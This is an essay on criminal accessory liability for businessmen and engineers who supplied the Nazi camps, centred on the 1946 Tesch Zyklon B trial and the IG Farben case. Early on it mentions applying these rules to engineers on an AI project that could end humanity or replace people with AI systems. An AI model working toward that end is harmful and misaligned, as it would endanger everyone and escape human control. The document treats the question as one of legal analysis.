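# Prosecutions of suppliers and engineers who knowingly enabled mass killing

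## What must be proved against someone who helped

Accessory liability is the criminal liability of people who help someone else commit a crime. After the Second World War, Allied courts applied it to businessmen and engineers who had equipped the Nazi concentration camps. Some had sold the pesticide that the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps, used in its gas chambers. Others had sat on the boards of the chemical firms behind the pesticide, or had designed the ovens in which the SS burned the bodies. Two pesticide dealers were hanged in 1946 after a British court convicted them. Two years later, an American tribunal acquitted directors of IG Farben, Germany's largest chemical company, of charges concerning the same gas, and Soviet authorities sentenced the oven engineers to twenty-five years in a penal colony.

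Those results differed largely because the courts reached different conclusions about what the men had known. They also differed partly because the courts applied different legal rules about how much help counts and whether a helper must want the crime or merely know about it. Courts still use these rules in cases against suppliers of chemicals, industrial goods and surveillance equipment. The rules are also the natural place to start when asking whether engineers could be criminally liable for working on a *replacement project*, meaning an AI project whose success could end humanity or put AI systems in its place.

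### Three elements

The *principal* commits the crime itself, like an SS man who gassed prisoners. The *accessory*, or accomplice, helps the principal without committing the crime. Lawyers call this help *aiding and abetting*, and it can be practical assistance, encouragement or moral support. To convict an accessory, a court must find that a principal committed a crime, that the accessory helped, and that the accessory had a guilty state of mind.

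An early, simple list of what must be proved comes from the Hamburg trial of Bruno Tesch, a dealer in the cyanide pesticide Zyklon B, and two of his staff. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947), the Judge Advocate, a lawyer who advised the officers on the bench, told them to be sure of three facts: that someone had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch's firm had supplied the gas, and that the accused knew it was for killing people. He added that he did not think they needed direction on the law. Lawyers still cite the case on aiding and abetting, although it has no reasoned ruling on why those facts were enough.

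Any one of the elements can be missing while the others are present. If a hypothetical wholesaler, Olsen, sells a cyanide fumigant to a prison camp commander who uses it only to fumigate the barracks, she is not an accessory to murder, even if she suspected he would kill prisoners with it (though some legal systems might charge her with an attempt). The principal does not have to stand trial or even be identified. No SS man stood trial with Tesch, and a medical orderly who told the court that he had himself gassed two hundred Russian prisoners appeared as a witness.

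Knowledge without help is not enough either. If Olsen's bookkeeper learns about the killings but has no part in the sales, he has not aided the crime. The usual standard is a *substantial contribution*, meaning help that had a significant effect on the crime, even if the crime might have happened without it. Tesch's technician, Joachim Drosihn, was acquitted after the Judge Advocate told the court that knowledge alone could not make him guilty if he had no power to influence or prevent the deliveries.

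### The ladder of mental states

Most of the difficulty concerns the guilty mind. Suppose the commander kills prisoners with some of what Olsen ships, and her deliveries make a substantial contribution to the killing. Olsen intends to make the sale in every case, but her attitude to the killing can vary.

The highest level is *purpose*, meaning that Olsen sells the fumigant so that the commander can kill with it. She need not hate the prisoners. Their deaths are still part of her plan if she wants them dead only so that a relative can take over their land.

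Olsen acts with *knowledge* if the commander has told her what the tins are for and she fills the order just to make the sale. She would be just as content if he used them on lice. If the prisoners somehow survived, she would still have made her sale, whereas a supplier who acted with the purpose of killing them would have failed. Nobody can be completely certain what a customer will do next month, and knowledge does not require it. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, counts awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events" as knowledge.

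Now suppose Olsen's driver comes back from the camp and begins to describe what he saw there. She cuts him off, and the next day she arranges for the camp's letters to go to someone else's desk. This is *wilful blindness*. She strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law, the United States Supreme Court required that a person both believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A mere lack of curiosity is not enough. Many courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, since otherwise a dealer could escape liability by deliberately avoiding the evidence.

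*Conditional intent*, which continental lawyers call *dolus eventualis*, involves less certainty and no attempt to avoid the truth. Suppose Olsen thinks there is a real chance, perhaps one in four, that the commander is gassing people. She considers that risk, accepts it, and ships the goods. In the German jurist Reinhard Frank's formula, the person tells himself that he will act however things turn out. German law treats conditional intent as a form of intention, sufficient for both murder and helping in a murder.

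Common-law systems such as the English and American ones have no exact equivalent. Their nearest category is *recklessness*, the conscious taking of a serious risk without good reason. It covers Olsen whether she accepted the deaths or saw the same one-in-four risk and persuaded herself that the commander was a decent man who would never do such a thing. A German court would call her negligent in the second case. The difference between acceptance and hope is very small, and a judge usually has to guess at it from what the person did.

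In ordinary *negligence*, it never occurs to Olsen that the fumigant might be used to kill people, although it would have occurred to any careful dealer. For example, a camp of a thousand prisoners orders enough fumigant for fifty thousand, and she is pleased with the month's sales without wondering why the camp needs so much.

To convict someone as an accessory to an international crime, courts have mostly required one of the more culpable mental states. The main dispute is between a *knowledge test*, which requires only that the helper knew her help would assist the crime, and a *purpose test*, which requires that she acted in order to facilitate it. Some national courts in continental Europe accept the lower standard of conditional intent. Negligence is not enough under any of these approaches.

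These mental states are harder to tell apart in practice than in definition, because a court must infer them from evidence such as invoices, travel reports and secretaries' testimony. The same enormous order from a small camp could be evidence that Olsen knew, that she deliberately avoided finding out, or that she was incompetent.

### The crimes and the courts

A *war crime* is a serious breach of the laws of armed conflict, such as the murder of prisoners of war or of civilians in occupied territory. The case against Tesch relied on Article 46 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, which requires an occupying army to respect the lives of the people it rules. The article does not mention suppliers, but the United Nations War Crimes Commission concluded from the verdict that the laws of war bind anybody in a position to assist in their violation, including civilians engaged in commerce. Those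 laws protected the enemy's people and largely did not cover a government's treatment of its own, so the charge referred only to "allied nationals", although a former member of the Auschwitz camp staff testified that German deportees were also among the dead.

Lawyers developed the idea of a *crime against humanity* to fill that gap. It means murder, enslavement or another grave act committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, whatever the victims' nationality. One such crime is *extermination*, which means mass killing during such an attack. *Genocide* is killing, or one of a few other acts such as preventing births, with intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. The United Nations adopted the Genocide Convention in December 1948, too late for the British, American and Soviet courts to apply it to the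 camps' suppliers.

The courts differed a good deal. British military courts tried only war crimes, under the Royal Warrant, a set of regulations that the Crown issued in June 1945. Their judges were army officers, and the courts could accept sworn written statements as evidence. In Tesch's case, the judges were a brigadier, a lieutenant colonel and a major. Britain claimed jurisdiction in that case mainly on the ground that the occupying powers had taken over supreme authority in Germany, and did not allege that any British citizen had died.

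American tribunals at Nuremberg applied Control Council Law No. 10, which the four occupying powers enacted in December 1945. The law covered crimes against humanity as well as war crimes and expressly included accessories. Their judges were American lawyers who gave written reasons, so the record of the IG Farben case contains far more of the court's reasoning than that of the Hamburg case.

Soviet bodies are the least transparent. Some held public trials. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum describes a military tribunal in Berlin that tried sixteen people from the Sachsenhausen camp in October 1947 and convicted all of them in little over a week. But the Soviet state also used administrative boards that could sentence a prisoner based on his file, without a public hearing.

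National courts have heard the other cases, from the West German courts that tried the manager of the company marketing Zyklon B to Dutch and French courts in this century. The United Nations set up the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) in 1993, and its judges developed much of the modern law on aiding and abetting. The permanent International Criminal Court has operated since 2002. The old supplier cases remained in use throughout. When the Yugoslav general Ojdanić appealed, his lawyers included the trial of Bruno Tesch among the authorities they filed with the ICTY (2009).

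### Who supplied what

Zyklon B was hydrogen cyanide packed in an absorbent material that released the gas on contact with air. Its ordinary use throughout the war was killing lice and other vermin, which makes it a clear case of *dual-use goods*. The fullest account of how it reached the camps is in *Degussa in the National Socialist Era*, a company history from Evonik, Degussa's corporate successor.

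| Stage | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Dessauer Werke in Dessau; Kaliwerke in Kolin, Bohemia | Made the finished pesticide, with a stabiliser from IG Farben and a warning agent from Schering |
| First purchase | Degussa, Frankfurt | Bought the product from the makers and resold it |
| Marketing | Degesch, Frankfurt | Acted as clearing house between makers and distributors |
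| Regional agency | Tesch and Stabenow, Hamburg | Sold it east of the river Elbe and supplied the German military and the SS |
| Use | SS | Fumigated barracks and clothing, and killed prisoners |

A sister agency, Heerdt and Lingler, had the sales territory west of the Elbe. The table shows sales rather than deliveries. The prosecutor in Hamburg explained that Tesch's firm took the orders and the manufacturers sent the tins directly to the customer. In a sworn statement now at The National Archives, Tesch said that from 1943 even state customers' orders passed through a central medical depot in Berlin. In a supply chain like this, almost everyone is at some distance from the gas chamber.

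The Nuernberg Military Tribunal in the IG Farben case found that IG Farben and Degussa each held 42.5 percent of Degesch and a third firm, Goldschmidt, held the remaining 15 percent. Five of the eleven members of Degesch's board came from IG Farben's own management board. But Degussa had controlled Degesch before the other two firms bought in, and it continued to provide the managing directors. BASF's *Chemical Warfare Agents and Zyklon B* cites newer research for the view that Degesch remained part of Degussa's business. BASF, as a successor to IG Farben, has an obvious interest in that view, but Degussa's successor, Evonik, considers it unlikely that Degesch's manager worked without Degussa's control. Prosecutors nonetheless never charged a member of Degussa's board.

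By Evonik's figures, the SS killed about one million people with about 1 percent of the Zyklon B produced. A director who saw only total sales could therefore have missed the killing altogether. In *Profits and Persecution* (1998), the historian Peter Hayes put Degesch's profit on its sales to Auschwitz and Majdanek between 1941 and 1944 at only about 40,000 marks, or at most $16,000. Such a small profit makes it difficult to argue that anyone at Degesch wanted the murders for the money, which matters a great deal if the law requires purpose.

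Topf and Sons, a family firm in Erfurt that made furnaces and malting equipment, was a contractor in the camps' building programme and had no part in this chain. It began supplying the SS with ovens in 1939, and according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Topf and Sons*, the SS came to account for 40 percent of its oven sales. At Auschwitz its client was the SS Central Construction Management, an office of some thirty engineers and architects. According to the Topf & Sons Place of Remembrance's *Accessories and Accomplices within the Company*, the firm delivered both the ovens and ventilation systems for gas chambers for the four large crematoria that opened in spring 1943 at Birkenau, the camp's killing centre. Unlike Tesch's tins, which came from ordinary stock, this equipment was designed by Topf's engineers to the client's needs.

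### The number of dead

Trial records give figures for Auschwitz that historians no longer accept. The prosecutor in Hamburg told the court that the SS had killed four and a half million people there with Zyklon B. The Auschwitz-Birkenau Memorial and Museum's *Why did the change in the number of Auschwitz victims not affect...* traces how such numbers arose. A Soviet commission put the toll at four million in 1945. Rudolf Höss, the camp's former commandant, testified at Nuremberg to at least two and a half million but later withdrew the figure as much too high. The Polish court that tried him in 1947 put the toll at three million.

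The Soviet commission based its estimate largely on the capacity of the crematoria. According to the Auschwitz-Birkenau Memorial and Museum, it multiplied that capacity by the time the crematoria had been in operation, reached 5.2 million, and then deducted for stoppages and for transports that never arrived. The historian Franciszek Piper worked from archival documents instead and concluded that the Germans deported about 1.3 million people to Auschwitz and killed about 1.1 million of them.

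That is now the standard estimate. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Auschwitz* lists about one million Jews among the dead, along with 70,000 to 75,000 Poles, some 21,000 Roma, over 14,000 captured Soviet soldiers and 10,000 to 15,000 people from other groups. Most died in the gas chambers, but shooting, hunger and disease also killed many. The inflated figure in Hamburg did not affect the proof of the principal's crime, because the charge against Tesch did not depend on any particular number of deaths.

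## How a court inferred knowledge: the trial of Tesch, Weinbacher and Drosihn

British investigators arrested Bruno Tesch in September 1945. According to Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Das Geschäft mit Zyklon B* (2017), an exhibition panel about his firm, one of his employees had reported him, claiming that Tesch knew the SS was using the firm's gas to murder people. A British military court tried him with his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and his senior technician, Joachim Drosihn, at the Curiohaus in Hamburg from 1 to 8 March 1946 (Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme, *Tesch & Stabenow*, 2017). Some later accounts give the wrong year, including JTA's *Germans Burned Documents on Poisoning of Jews in Nazi Camps*, which puts the death sentences in 1947.

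The prosecution charged the three men with supplying poison gas for the extermination of Allied nationals in concentration camps between 1 January 1941 and 31 March 1945, "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used". All three pleaded not guilty. Nearly the whole trial was about whether they had known. The defence accepted that the SS had gassed people at Auschwitz. Tesch's lawyer questioned whose gas the SS had used, but he argued mainly about what his client had known.

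Tesch founded the firm in 1924 with a partner, Paul Stabenow, and had been its sole owner since June 1942. The prosecutor, Major Draper, said the firm distributed gas and gassing equipment, sent out technicians to fumigate buildings, and taught soldiers and SS men how to use the gas. Tesch travelled for as many as 200 days a year. While he was away, Weinbacher ran the office as *Prokurist*, an employee with a general power under German commercial law to act for the firm. A German barrister told the court that doing business with a *Prokurist* was the same as doing business with the head of the firm. Drosihn, a zoologist, fumigated ships in the Hamburg docks, advised on scientific questions and checked whether delousing chambers worked.

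The Judge Advocate's three facts (the gassing, the supply of the gas and the accused's knowledge of its use) are a convenient way to sort the witnesses, although he listed them only after the officers had heard all the evidence.

### The gassing and the supply

Three witnesses described the killing, but only Wilhelm Bahr also connected Tesch personally with the SS. Bahr was a medical orderly who had gassed two hundred Russian prisoners at the Neuengamme camp. In 1942 he had attended a course on prussic acid (hydrogen cyanide) that Tesch taught at an SS hospital in Oranienburg, but he said Tesch had not taught him the procedure he used on the prisoners. His evidence therefore showed that Tesch trained SS men to handle the gas, which was an open part of the firm's business, but did not suggest that he trained them to kill.

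Perry Broad had worked in the commandant's office at Auschwitz from June 1942. He described gassings there and listed the victims he knew of, including Jews from six countries, German deportees and Gypsies. Charles Bendel, a prisoner who had been a doctor in the camp, said that the SS had killed a million people there with Zyklon B between February 1944 and January 1945. That cannot be right if the total for the camp's whole existence was about 1.1 million.

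Karl Ruehmling, a bookkeeper and assistant gassing master at the firm, testified that it sent Zyklon B to Auschwitz, Sachsenhausen and Neuengamme, with the largest consignments going to Auschwitz. Alfred Zaun, who was in charge of the bookkeeping, agreed that Auschwitz received the most. The prosecutor claimed that the quantities kept growing until, in early 1944, Auschwitz was getting nearly two tons a month.

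### Three employees and a missing report

The prosecution's direct evidence of Tesch's knowledge came from three former employees. Their stories overlap, but they are not the same story.

Emil Sehm, a bookkeeper and accountant, said that in the autumn of 1942 he came across one of the reports Tesch dictated after business trips in the firm's files. According to Sehm, Tesch described a meeting at which leading members of the Wehrmacht, the German armed forces, told him that they were shooting growing numbers of Jews, that burying the bodies was becoming unhygienic, and that they proposed to use prussic acid instead. In Sehm's account, Tesch suggested using the gas on people much as the firm used it on vermin, and agreed to train SS men to do it. Sehm said he made a note of what he had read and took it away. He showed or described the note to an old friend, Wilhelm Pook, who advised him to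 get rid of it, and he burnt it the next day.

Erna Biagini, a stenographer in charge of the registry, also remembered a travel report from about 1942. She recalled a statement in it that Zyklon B could be used to kill human beings as well as vermin. But she denied seeing anything about a conference with the military high command or any proposal by Tesch.

Anna Uenzelmann, another stenographer, recalled Tesch telling her that Zyklon B was being used to gas human beings. He told her this after dictating a travel report on his return from Berlin in about June 1942. She said he seemed as terrified and shocked as she was.

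It is unclear whether all three had the same report in mind, because the United Nations War Crimes Commission's law report mentions no copy of it among the exhibits. The law report is a summary, however, and the Commission's staff had seen only an extract from one of the documents in evidence. According to JTA, Zaun later told a German court that an engineer had deliberately burnt papers about gas shipments to Auschwitz when the Nazi state collapsed. That might help explain gaps in the firm's records, although Zaun was talking about shipping papers, not Tesch's account of his journeys.

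Sehm's story is the most incriminating of the three and also the easiest to attack. Tesch's lawyer, Zippel, pointed out that Sehm had said the files were kept locked up, which many other witnesses denied. None of the typists who might have typed the report knew of it. Zippel also found it incredible that a careful man would dictate an account of a top-secret meeting, leave it where anyone in the office could read it, and then chat about it with his staff. Pook and his wife backed Sehm on some points, but they had discussed the events of 1942 after he gave evidence and before they did. The Judge Advocate called this "undoubtedly unfortunate", and it greatly weakens their support.

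The argument from secrecy is good against Sehm but weaker against the other two. Biagini worked in the registry and had to read reports to file them. Tesch suggested that the passage she had read might have recorded an exchange with a pupil on one of his courses, rather than dismissing her as a fantasist. He was therefore willing to accept that his own files might have contained a sentence about killing people with Zyklon B, and that the subject might have come up in front of him at least once.

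Uenzelmann is probably the best witness of the three. She did not have to remember the wording of a document, and a person inventing a story to get Tesch hanged would hardly have added that the news horrified him. Tesch simply denied making the remarks.

Uenzelmann's account of Tesch differs from Sehm's. Sehm described a consultant who recommended a way of killing people and offered to train the killers, while Uenzelmann described a man who learned that the gas was being used to kill people and kept filling the orders. In both accounts Tesch knew what the gas was for, but only in Sehm's does he come close to acting for the purpose of the killing. The court never said which account it believed. It did not have to choose because the charge required only knowledge, which is partly why later lawyers could cite the case in support of the knowledge test.

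The prosecution also submitted a sworn statement from Rudolf Diels, a former senior government official, who claimed that it was common knowledge in Germany in 1943 that gas was being used to kill people. He did not come to court, so the defence could not question him. Even if his claim was true, he said nothing about Tesch himself.

### "Every little thing about his business"

Tesch told the court that he had neither known nor heard anything about the killing of prisoners with prussic acid. He said he had never been to Auschwitz and had no reason to think that the camps were badly run. He did not consider the deliveries very high, since Auschwitz was a large camp that also administered others in occupied Poland. His lawyer added that Tesch thought of Auschwitz as a transit camp, where people constantly came and went, so frequent delousing would be necessary. Nine other defence witnesses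 followed, including doctors and chemists from public health institutes who confirmed that people all over Germany used Zyklon B against vermin. Another of the nine was Weinbacher's lawyer, Stumme, who testified about the German law on state secrets.

Zippel told the court that he had a duty to show both that Tesch had not known and that the law could not convict him even if he had known something. On the second point, he argued that the prosecution had accused Tesch only of supplying the means of killing. Supplying them, he said, could violate the laws of war only if they were necessarily intended to kill human beings, and a pesticide was not.

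Zippel's argument would have made a very generous rule for anyone selling dual-use goods. Under that rule, Olsen, the hypothetical wholesaler from the previous section, could ship fumigant to a commander who had told her in writing that he would gas his prisoners with it, and she would still be innocent because the fumigant also kills lice. The officers could not have convicted anyone if they had accepted this argument.

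In his closing speech, Draper conceded that Tesch had very little direct knowledge of how the SS used the gas, because of the fear and secrecy surrounding its work. Draper relied on the three employees to prove that direct knowledge, then asked the court to consider what else a man in Tesch's position must have realised. He argued that Tesch must have known how much gas his firm was supplying to Auschwitz, its second-largest customer in 1942 and 1943, and that he was too efficient for the SS to dupe him.

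The Judge Advocate left the decision to the officers, but told them that the strength of the prosecution's case lay less in the individual witnesses than in the kind of man Tesch was. Once they understood that, it followed that "he must have known every little thing about his business". He also passed on the prosecution's argument that Tesch and Weinbacher, both competent businessmen, had seemed sensitive under questioning about admitting that they had known the size of the deliveries to Auschwitz. The prosecution suggested that this was perhaps because they had known that such large deliveries could not possibly be for delousing clothes and disinfecting buildings.

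The reasoning assumes that a competent owner knows how much he sells to a large customer, and that someone who knew how much gas went to Auschwitz would have known that it could not all be for killing lice. The first assumption is plausible enough, at least for an owner who watches his accounts. The second depends on how much gas the camp would have needed for delousing, and Weinbacher's lawyer gave the court a good argument against it.

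### The deputy

The case against Weinbacher depended on that second step much more than the case against Tesch did, because no witness said that Weinbacher knew anything. The Judge Advocate told the court that there was no direct evidence against him. Nobody reported a conversation with him about the killing, and the firm's papers before the court contained nothing in his own words to suggest that he knew of it. That left what the Judge Advocate called "the general atmosphere and conditions of the firm itself".

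Draper dealt with Weinbacher briefly. He argued that Weinbacher had sole control of the firm for 200 days a year, with access to all the books, and had to read the travel reports to run the business properly in Tesch's absence. Weinbacher must therefore have known whatever Tesch knew. Weinbacher had testified that he dealt with the incoming mail and confirmed orders. According to The National Archives' *Statement at the trial of Bruno Tesch*, Tesch had also sworn that Weinbacher saw all the incoming orders, while denying that he himself knew of any "huge deliveries".

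Weinbacher replied that he had read only some of the travel reports, because there were too many, and that he had never seen one about killing Jews. Stumme said many reports went into the files unread. Sehm claimed to have found his by accident, and Biagini had read hers only because she had to file it. Weinbacher had also sworn that he never had a summary of what any single customer bought, since he left that to the accountants. If this was true, he may have confirmed dozens of orders from Auschwitz without adding them up.

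Weinbacher received a commission on the firm's profits in addition to his salary, and it is hard to know what to make of this. The commission gave him a reason to watch sales, especially the most profitable ones, but the Judge Advocate described the supply of gas as one of the firm's less profitable activities. The Judge Advocate asked the officers whether it was probable that Weinbacher would constantly watch the gas figures, "particularly since" he was on commission. Read literally, the question seems to help Weinbacher at least as much as it hurts him. But Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme notes that the firm's profit from Zyklon B rose sharply in 1942 and 1943, and a deputy with a share in the profits might well have looked into why.

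A better argument for Weinbacher's guilt rests on the testimony of Uenzelmann and Biagini. If Tesch told a stenographer what the SS was doing, and allowed a reference to it in the ordinary files, it would be odd for him to hide it from the man who ran the firm whenever he was away. This is a sensible guess, but it depends on believing the two women and on Tesch having talked to his deputy at least as freely as to his stenographer. Draper's broader claim that a deputy must know whatever his employer knows is much weaker, and it would justify convicting almost any second-in-command.

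Stumme also argued that Weinbacher, despite his title, was only an employee, like Sehm and Biagini. Both of them had admitted to knowing about the killing, or at least to having read about it, and nobody was prosecuting them. He asked why the court should treat Weinbacher differently. The Judge Advocate's direction about Drosihn suggests an answer.

### Why Drosihn went free

Drosihn spent 150 to 200 days a year travelling. He had checked delousing chambers at the Sachsenhausen and Ravensbrück camps and had been to Neuengamme, but he had never visited Auschwitz. He denied ever teaching SS men to use the gas, and Tesch said he could not remember Drosihn doing so. Drosihn's lawyer, Stegemann, noted that even Sehm had not claimed that Drosihn knew about the travel report. Every witness who was asked said Drosihn had nothing to do with the firm's sales. When both Tesch and Weinbacher were away,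 authority passed to Zaun, the bookkeeper, and not to Drosihn. Stegemann also cited his client's modest salary as evidence that he was junior.

Drosihn testified that he had once told Tesch he had seen things in the camps that were "contrary to human dignity". Tesch's own evidence contradicted this. Draper argued that the remark proved Tesch could not have believed all was well in the camps. He also argued that Drosihn must to some extent have been in the confidence of Tesch and Weinbacher.

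The Judge Advocate told the officers that, whatever Drosihn knew, he could be guilty only if he had been able to influence or stop the deliveries to Auschwitz, and they acquitted him.

This was not necessarily the reason, since the officers may have believed that he knew nothing. But the direction makes sense, because the help alleged in the charge was the supply of gas, and someone with no say over the supply had not contributed to it, whatever he knew. If Drosihn had maintained the chambers in which the SS killed people, his own technical work would have been the help, and his lack of influence over sales would have been irrelevant.

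This also separates Weinbacher from the clerks. Sehm could read about the killing, and Biagini could file a report about it, but neither had authority to refuse an order from the SS. Weinbacher did, at least while Tesch was travelling. Zaun is harder to distinguish from Weinbacher. He kept the books, had the figures for Auschwitz, and stood in for the two managers when both were away. Nobody charged him, and he testified for the prosecution. If the court was right to infer Weinbacher's knowledge from his access to the accounts and his authority in Tesch's absence, prosecutors could have built a similar, though weaker, case against Zaun.

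### Pleas and sentences

After the verdicts, the lawyers for the two convicted men asked for lighter sentences. Zippel now argued that if Tesch had known how the SS was using the gas and had consented to it, he had done so only under enormous pressure. He added that the SS would certainly have achieved its aims by other means if Tesch had refused, and that Tesch was merely an unimportant accessory. Stumme asked the court to consider Weinbacher's wife and three children. He argued that Weinbacher, as an employee, might have thought the final use of the gas was Tesch's responsibility, and that the SS would have handed Weinbacher to the Gestapo at once if he had stopped supplies. The Commission's summary of the evidence contains no mention of an actual threat to either man.

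The court sentenced both to death, and the British hanged them at Hamelin prison on 16 May 1946.

Zippel's claim that the SS would have managed without Tesch may well have been true. But it seems to show that Tesch, like Drosihn, could not have prevented the murders at Auschwitz, which is hard to reconcile with the direction about Drosihn. The two are consistent if what counts is power over the firm's contribution rather than over the crime as a whole. Tesch, unlike Drosihn, could have stopped the firm from selling the gas.

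### Would the orders have given the killing away?

The two defence lawyers made opposite arguments about the quantity of gas. Zippel argued that the SS had gassed so many people at Auschwitz that it must have had other suppliers besides Tesch. Stumme argued that killing people took so much less gas than killing insects that even half a million or a million murders would not have shown up in the orders. If Stumme was right, the number of dead did not imply a second supplier.

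Auschwitz had another source of gas. In *Report of Professor Robert Jan van Pelt*, the historian discusses invoices that Degesch, the marketing company, made out to an SS officer in early 1944 for gas bound for Oranienburg and Auschwitz. Draper was therefore wrong to rule out other suppliers on the ground that Tesch had a monopoly in the region. But this does little to help Tesch, because his firm was still the camp's main supplier, according to an account on PHDN, a French history website, and the Judge Advocate did not require it to be the only one.

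Stumme's argument is more serious because it concerns the second step in the reasoning about knowledge. Most of the relevant figures come from Zaun, who gave British investigators a sworn statement in October 1945. Jürgen Kalthoff and Martin Werner used these figures in their 1998 history of the firm, and Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme reproduces them. The camp totals in the table below are from van Pelt, who took them from the trial evidence.

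| Zyklon B sold by Tesch's firm, in kilograms | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | 79,069 | 119,458 |
| Army, through its medical depot | 11,232 | 19,982 |
| SS organisations, not counting the camps | 15,777 | 11,472 |
| All concentration camps | 9,132 | 18,303 |
| Auschwitz alone | 7,479 | 12,175 |

Auschwitz took about a tenth of the firm's sales in both 1942 and 1943. Deliveries in 1943 averaged roughly one ton a month, so the prosecution's figure of nearly two tons a month for early 1944 would mean they had almost doubled. That pace cannot have lasted long. The Gould Center's *Peter Hayes*, a notice about the historian's work, puts the camp's total purchases at some 23,000 kilograms, which leaves only about 3,300 for all years other than 1942 and 1943.

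The SS used only a small share of this gas to kill people. Hayes (2004), in *Degesch and Zyklon B*, puts it at perhaps 1 percent of wartime sales, much the same as Evonik does, and adds that the rest was used mainly to fumigate barracks, uniforms, trains, ships, warehouses and mills. That figure covers every customer, and the share at Auschwitz was higher, though still not very high. Using the estimates that Broad and Bendel gave as witnesses, van Pelt calculated that the SS would have needed between 2 and 4 percent of the gas Tesch's firm delivered to Auschwitz in 1943 for its murders there that year.

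So Stumme was right about the quantities. If the SS had stopped gassing people at the beginning of 1943 and changed nothing else, Weinbacher would have seen almost the same orders from Auschwitz. The court may have had difficulty seeing this because it had heard that the SS killed four and a half million people with gas at the camp. Officers who believed that figure would have thought the killing used more than four times as much gas as it did, which could have made the deliveries look more suspicious than they were.

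The French researcher Jean-Claude Pressac objected to the trial on much the same ground. In a commentary that PHDN reproduces, he complained that the questioning of witnesses wrongly implied that nearly all the gas delivered to Auschwitz was used for killing, and he called the trial "of doubtful validity". He goes too far, because the misunderstanding about quantities weakens the inference from the orders but does not affect Uenzelmann's account of what Tesch had told her.

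The figures can also be used against Tesch and Weinbacher in another way. Even if the killing did not make the orders large, they might still have been unusual enough to alert an expert in fumigation. In 1942 Auschwitz held about a third of the prisoners in the camps that Tesch's firm supplied, but it received 82 percent of the gas that went to those camps. Sachsenhausen, which was about the same size that year, received a fifth as much as Auschwitz. In 1943 Auschwitz held a little over half of the prisoners and received about two thirds of the gas. It also received more than all the SS organisations outside the camps combined. Anyone who had compared these figures would have noticed that Auschwitz was unusual.

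Some of the innocent explanations for the gas deliveries were true. Auschwitz had a typhus epidemic in 1942, and lice spread typhus. The barracks at Birkenau had no running water and were almost impossible to keep clean. Van Pelt calculated how much gas the camp could have used in 1943 to fumigate barracks, prisoners' clothing, railway wagons and the belongings that the SS had stolen from deportees. He was answering Holocaust deniers, who claimed that delousing had used up all the gas, so he made generous assumptions about delousing and showed that plenty was still left for killing. After he corrected a small error, the unexplained remainder was at least 1,290 kilograms, or about a tenth of the year's deliveries. With less generous assumptions, it could have been more than twice that.

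A tenth was more than enough for van Pelt's purpose, but not nearly enough for the prosecution's in 1946. The prosecution had suggested that deliveries on this scale could not possibly be for delousing and disinfection, but on van Pelt's assumptions about nine tenths of them could have been. A dealer in Hamburg who had never seen the camp could not have detected the remaining tenth unless he knew the volume of its buildings, the number of its prisoners and how often the SS fumigated.

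He could not have relied on comparisons with other camps either. The amount of gas per prisoner varied about threefold among the camps for which van Pelt had figures. The SS murdered people with Zyklon B at Majdanek too, but in 1943 the camp received only about half as much gas per prisoner as Sachsenhausen, where van Pelt found no regular use of it for killing. Someone checking the firm's accounts for signs of murder might therefore have suspected Sachsenhausen rather than Majdanek.

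Tesch's conviction can survive this, because it does not need the deliveries as proof that he knew. If Uenzelmann was telling the truth, Tesch knew by June 1942, and his firm supplied Auschwitz with more than twelve tons of gas in the following year alone. The charge did go back to January 1941, eight months before the SS first killed prisoners at Auschwitz with Zyklon B and well over a year before any witness could show that Tesch knew. A court that gave reasons would have had to say when his guilt began, but it would still have found a great many sales after that date.

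Weinbacher's conviction is much harder to defend. Without the argument from quantity, the case against him rests only on his authority, his access to the files and his work for a man who probably knew. He may well have known. But everything the court heard is also consistent with a busy deputy who confirmed orders for a common pesticide and left the totals to the accountants. In the IG Farben case two years later, American judges refused to infer knowledge from the volume of deliveries alone.

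## Where the inference failed: the IG Farben directors and the manager of Degesch

Three American judges heard that case in Nuremberg as Military Tribunal VI. According to Lindner's *A History of the I.G. Farben Trial*, the presiding judge, Curtis Shake, had served on the Indiana Supreme Court, James Morris sat on the Supreme Court of North Dakota, and Paul Hebert was the dean of a law school in Louisiana.

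According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Subsequent Nuremberg Proceedings, Case #6, The IG Farben Case*, prosecutors indicted 24 men in May 1947. The tribunal judged only 23 of them, in July 1948, because Max Brüggemann was too ill to stand trial. United States Military Tribunal VI's *Decision and Judgment of the Tribunal, Statement by Judge Hebert, and Sentences* (1948) records 152 trial days, 189 witnesses and more than 6,000 documents. The Hamburg trial of Tesch and his staff had taken eight days.

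The indictment had five counts. The judges acquitted everyone of planning aggressive war and of conspiring to do so, and acquitted three men of criminal membership in the SS. They convicted nine men of plundering property in occupied countries and five of crimes connected with forced labour. Fritz ter Meer was the only man in both groups, so thirteen men were sentenced, to terms of one and a half to eight years, and the other ten were acquitted on all counts.

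The count on forced labour included the supply of Zyklon B. The judges had no doubt that Degesch, which marketed the gas, had supplied large quantities of it to the SS and that the SS had used it for mass killing. They had to decide whether any of the defendants had known this.

### Three seats on the Degesch board

The prosecution linked IG Farben to the gas through the company's large share in Degesch and its five seats on the Degesch board. Three of the five directors were on trial: Heinrich Hörlein, Carl Wurster and Wilhelm Mann, who chaired the board. Brüggemann was the fourth, and the fifth had died.

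The judges found that these men had no "persuasive influence" on how Degesch did business and no significant knowledge of what its customers did with the product. The board seldom met, and the reports its members received were "not very enlightening". The judges thought the board existed mainly to give shareholders seats in recognition of their investment. Gerhard Peters ran the company under the general supervision of executives at Degussa, the other large shareholder. Degesch's office was in Degussa's building, and its staff were hired and paid on the same terms as Degussa's own.

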